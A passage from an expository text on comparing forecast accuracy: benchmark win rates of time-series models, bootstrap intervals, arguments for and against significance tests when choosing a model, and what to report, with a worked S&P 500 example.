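| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

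The two measures usually agree, but AutoETS, an automatic exponential smoothing method, is an exception. It has a higher win rate than LightGBM and the seasonal naive forecast, yet its typical error is 27% larger than the seasonal naive error, because it does fairly well on many tasks and very badly on a few. Moghadasi and Ghaderi saw similar failures when its probabilistic forecasts of Wikipedia views produced losses of around 10¹⁴. A ranking by win rate alone would hide this risk.

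Shchur and colleagues use a *paired bootstrap* to show how certain a difference is. They draw 100 tasks with replacement, keep all the models' results on each task together, and recalculate the pairwise win rate and skill score. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the interval for a win rate excludes 50%, one model wins significantly more often than the other. For 13 wins in 20, the interval would run from roughly 45% to 85%, so the difference would not be significant, but a reader would see how large the advantage might be.

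By this method, Chronos-2 was significantly better than every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate, and either could come second with a slightly different set of tasks.

These intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and 21 models form 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about ten intervals would exclude 50% by chance. The bootstrap also treats the tasks as independent, although some use the same data at different frequencies, such as the hourly, daily, weekly and monthly output of one Texan power grid. The ranking hardly changed when Shchur and colleagues gave each subject area or each frequency the same total weight, which supports the order of the models but not the width of the intervals. Resampling all the tasks from one source together would give more accurate intervals.

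A benchmark also needs a rule for missing results. If a pretrained model's developers report that it has already trained on a task's data, the benchmark replaces its score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This happened to Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks, so its win rate of 67.4% partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's scores. Chronos-Bolt's own win rate was 67.0%. The other models' order stayed the same when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks on which any remaining model's score had been replaced.

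## Choosing a model and reporting the comparison

A company that needs a sales forecast tomorrow has to choose a model even if no test can tell which is more accurate, whereas a researcher comparing the same models can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Forecasters often treat the two problems alike and keep a simple benchmark unless a more complex model beats it by a statistically significant margin, as though using the complex model required the same evidence as publishing a claim that it is more accurate.

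### Kunst's objection

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argued that this practice is wrong in principle, not only because the tests have low power. Any two forecasting models are rough approximations of a far more complicated economy, so their expected losses could be exactly equal only by coincidence. Almost nobody therefore believes the null hypothesis that they are equal.

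Kunst also pointed out that a forecaster has to choose from a short list. The lowest AIC or the lowest error on held-out data always identifies a model to use. A test adds a range of results that favor neither model, which Kunst called a "demilitarized zone". In simulations with 100 observations for estimation and ten forecasts for scoring, a two-sided 5% test gave no decision in roughly 90% of cases.

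In practice the simple model is then chosen by default. Kunst saw little reason for this, because a complex model costs a forecasting institute little to run. Comparing models on held-out errors already penalises complexity, as AIC does. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, note that when a model has one extra parameter, choosing by AIC amounts in large samples to a test at a level of almost 16%. Also requiring significance at the 5% level lowers this to at most 5%, and to 0.8% if the two decisions were independent.

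Choosing the model with the lower average loss is the same as running a Diebold-Mariano test with a critical value of zero. A one-sided 5% test raises that value to 1.645, which favours the benchmark. Suppose the other model is truly better by one standard error of the average loss difference. Under a normal approximation, it would be chosen about 84% of the time by comparing average losses, but only about 26% of the time by the 5% test.

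| Rule | Picks the better model if it is the benchmark | Picks the better model if it is the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Lower average loss | 84% | 84% |
| Challenger only if significant | 99.6% | 26% |

If the two models are equally likely to be better, keeping the benchmark unless the other model is significantly better lowers the share of correct choices from 84% to 63%. This rule raises the share only if the benchmark had at least a 79% chance of being better before anyone saw the data.

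The objection that the null is implausible is weaker. Even if the expected losses are never exactly equal, a two-sided 5% test with the right size rejects in favour of the worse forecast in at most 2.5% of samples, so a rejection is still good evidence of which forecast is better.

### Later forecasts with and without a test

Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, checked whether requiring significance leads to better forecasts. For each of many artificial processes, they did the following 1,000 times:

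1. Simulate a series of 100 or 200 observations.
2. Forecast the second half, apart from the last observation, with a simple and a complex model estimated on an expanding window.
3. Choose a model, either by the lower mean squared error or by keeping the simple model unless the complex one is significantly better at the 5% level.
4. Forecast the last observation with the chosen model and record the squared error.

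The simple model was an autoregression, and the complex one was usually an ARMA model, which combines a series' recent values with recent forecast errors. The 2018 paper added series of 50 observations and compared six rules for choosing a model. The first rule used the lower held-out error alone. Four more followed that rule with a test: the Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values, the same test with bootstrap critical values, Clark and McCracken's F-type test with bootstrap critical values, or Giacomini and White's conditional test. The sixth used AIC on the full sample.

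When the data came from an ARMA(1,1) model, the two models were nested. In the 2011 study, requiring a significant difference before choosing the larger model increased later forecast errors for almost every parameter value, except some where the simple model was true. Even when recent errors mattered most, the test kept the simple model in about 20% of samples. In the 2018 study, the bootstrap tests helped with 50 observations if the simple model was true or nearly so, but the gains mostly disappeared with 100 observations. The Giacomini-White test and the Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values kept the simple model far too often. AIC did about as well as the bootstrap tests and took much less computing time.

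The test did better when neither model matched the process. Costantini and Kunst simulated 48 versions of a larger ARMA process and compared an autoregression with two lags against the smaller ARMA model. With 100 observations, requiring a significant test result reduced the later error in 34 versions and increased it in 10, and the average error over all 48 fell by about 0.5%. With 200 observations, it reduced the error in 25 versions and increased it in 12, but the average error rose by about 0.1%, because the largest increase was 5.5% and the largest reduction 1.9%.

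In this design, the bootstrap version of the Diebold-Mariano test was the worst rule for most parameter values. It takes its critical values from data simulated with the simple model, which was usually not the true process. A method can choose badly in that situation even if it has the right size when the null model is true.

The other two designs imitated real economies. One generated US output growth from equations that differ between recessions and expansions, and the other generated inflation from a three-variable model of the British economy. The table gives the mean squared error of the last forecast (in units of 0.0001 for output growth).

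| Process and length | Always simple | Always complex | Lower past error | Complex only if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth, 100 | 1.115 | 1.133 | 1.113 | 1.112 |
| US growth, 200 | 1.037 | 1.044 | 1.041 | 1.038 |
| UK inflation (2011), 100 | 0.189 | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.187 |
| UK inflation (2011), 200 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| UK inflation (2018), 100 | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
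| UK inflation (2018), 200 | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

For inflation, requiring significance brought the results closer to those of always using the simple model. This reduced accuracy in 2011, when the complex model forecast better, and improved it in 2018, when the simple model did. The 2018 paper does not explain why the ranking reversed, and it still concludes that the test is harmful in this design, although its figures show an improvement. For output growth, the differences are too small to matter. With 200 observations, the forecast chosen without a test was closer to the outcome in 118 samples, the one chosen with a test was closer in 106, and the two were identical in the other 776.

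Kunst found the same dependence on the default model in 2003. The test generally improved later forecasts when the default was an autoregression, which forecast robustly in short samples. When the default was a model based only on recent errors, the test made forecasts worse if the process was mainly autoregressive. *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2021), the journal version of the later work, reports some gains from testing in small samples but finds that the evidence is mostly against it. The designs show that the test helps when the default is the better model, but a forecaster does not know in advance whether it is.

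### Three replies

Supporters of testing argue that it protects readers from false claims. Koning and colleagues, whom Armstrong quotes, warn that researchers who rely on descriptive statistics alone may reach wrong conclusions. The simulations do not contradict this, because they measure the errors of someone choosing a forecast, not the reliability of published findings. If a new model is exactly as good as its benchmark, it will have the lower average loss in about half of all samples, so a one-sided 5% test reduces the rate of false claims from about 50% to 5%. A false claim can also mislead everyone who builds on it, whereas a forecaster who picks the wrong one of two nearly equal models loses almost nothing.

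This protection works only if the test accounts for the search that produced the model. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) trained 180 simple recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time, to forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. They used six network sizes, with 30 random starts for each. The best run had a root mean squared error of 52.99 index points, just below the 53.16 for a no-change forecast. But the average error for every size was at least 3 points higher than that of the no-change forecast, so a paper that reported only the best run would have claimed an improvement that the other runs did not support.

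The second reply is that changing models costs money and staff time. It does, but a significance test does not measure those costs. Suppose a change costs $10,000 and the company will make 500 forecasts with the new model, so it has to save at least $20 per forecast. If the loss differences are independent with a standard deviation of $100, a one-sided 5% test requires an average saving of about $33 with 25 past forecasts and $3.30 with 2,500. The test could therefore lead the company to reject a worthwhile change in the small sample or make a wasteful one in the large sample. The company can account for the cost directly by comparing the estimated saving with $20.

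The third reply is that a simple benchmark deserves preference because complex models often disappoint. The simulations partly support this, since preferring the simpler model often helped in short series, but they do not support using a 5% test to set the strength of the preference. In the output-growth design, a 10% test gave better forecasts than a 5% test with 100 observations and made no difference with 200. Costantini and Kunst point out that a criterion with a stronger penalty for complexity would have the same effect without any test. Preferring the benchmark is most reasonable where experience shows that it usually wins, as the no-change forecast probably does for exchange rates.

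So the first reply holds for published claims, while the other two support setting a threshold that reflects actual costs and experience. Armstrong cites a related simulation by Goodwin and Lawton, in which correcting every judgmental forecast for systematic bias produced more accurate forecasts than correcting only when a test was significant.

### Reading a non-rejection

With few forecasts, even a large difference in accuracy may not be significant. In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) used simulations to find how large the difference has to be. The table shows the reduction in mean squared error needed for significance in a one-sided 5% test, converted from some of his critical values. The errors are normally distributed, and each model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next.

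| Forecasts | Errors of the two models uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 56% | 34% |
| 40 | 48% | 44% | 26% |
| 80 | 37% | 34% | 19% |
| 160 | 28% | 25% | 14% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in mean squared forecast error typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. With 40 forecasts, a test can fail to reject equal accuracy even when the difference is one that most users would consider large.

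Sitaula and Opitz's study of the S&P 500 has more data. They took the two network designs with the lowest average errors, a three-layer recurrent network and an LSTM (a recurrent network built to retain information for longer). For each design, they averaged the forecasts of ten networks and compared the result with the no-change forecast over 966 trading days. A positive loss difference means the no-change forecast did better.

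| Network | Root mean squared error | Average loss difference | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.90 | 79.5 | 1.35 | 0.18 | −36 to 195 |
| Three-layer recurrent | 53.71 | 58.5 | 1.15 | 0.25 | −41 to 158 |
| No change | 53.16 | – | – | – | – |

Dividing the LSTM's published difference in mean squared error, 79.5, by its test statistic, 1.35, gives a standard error of 58.9. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 79.5. The no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 2,826, so the LSTM's error could be anywhere from 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher than that. The same calculation for the other network gives a range from 1.5% lower to 5.6% higher.

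Sitaula and Opitz write that the test set lacks the power to demonstrate any meaningful difference. They also write that the failure to reject is informative, because it means that the networks add no forecasting value beyond repeating today's close, or at least none detectable in 966 days. This second interpretation does not follow, because when power is low, a failure to reject is only weak evidence of equal accuracy.

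The data are more informative than the first reading suggests, because the intervals rule out any reduction in mean squared error of more than about 1.5%. Earlier studies reported cuts of 30 to 40% in root mean squared error, equivalent to 51 to 64% in mean squared error. The data are clearly incompatible with gains of that size for these networks. The evidence is stronger still because the two designs were chosen using the same 966 days as the comparison, which favours the networks.

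Someone who wants to show that two forecasts are equally accurate for practical purposes should set a margin in advance and check whether the whole interval lies inside it. Both networks pass with a margin of 10% of the no-change forecast's mean squared error, but neither passes with a margin of 5%.

Regardless of the above, a forecaster choosing between only these options for tomorrow should use the no-change forecast, which had the lower error and has no parameters to train.

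### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge a comparison and to repeat it with other choices. The table lists what to report, using the S&P 500 study as an example.

| Item | What to state | In the S&P 500 study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the comparison is between recorded forecasts, methods or models | Networks trained once, so the result concerns these fitted networks |
| Loss function | The function, its units and why it suits the user | Squared error in index points, so a 1% miss counts for more when the index is high |
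| Horizon | How far ahead, and whether forecasts overlap | One day, no overlap |
| Estimation window | Fixed, rolling or expanding, and its length | Fixed, the first 80% of a sample from 2006 to 2025 |
| Split point | The date, the reason for it and whether anyone tried others | One split, and the paper suggests several rolling test periods for future work |
| Data vintage | Whether the models saw only figures available at the time | Prices need no vintage, but the study filled in monthly unemployment figures within their own month, which may have given the models values before their release |
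| Variance method and bandwidth | The estimator, the bandwidth rule and the critical values | The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version, which ignores autocorrelation at one step |
| Number of models tried | Every model, setting and random start, including failures | 24 network designs with 30 runs each, and five linear models |
| Size of the difference | The average loss difference with an interval, also as a percentage | Average differences, from which a reader can work out the intervals |
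| Plot of loss differences | The differences over time, to show breaks, trends and outliers | None, so a reader cannot see whether a few volatile days produced the gap |

Researchers should also report comparisons that found no significant difference. Armstrong cites evidence of a bias against publishing papers that fail to reject their null hypothesis. This bias makes new models look better in the published record than they would in the full set of results.

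The main result should give the size of the difference and its interval before the p-value. For the LSTM, that means reporting that its mean squared error over 966 trading days was 2.8% higher than the no-change forecast's, with a 95% interval from 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher.
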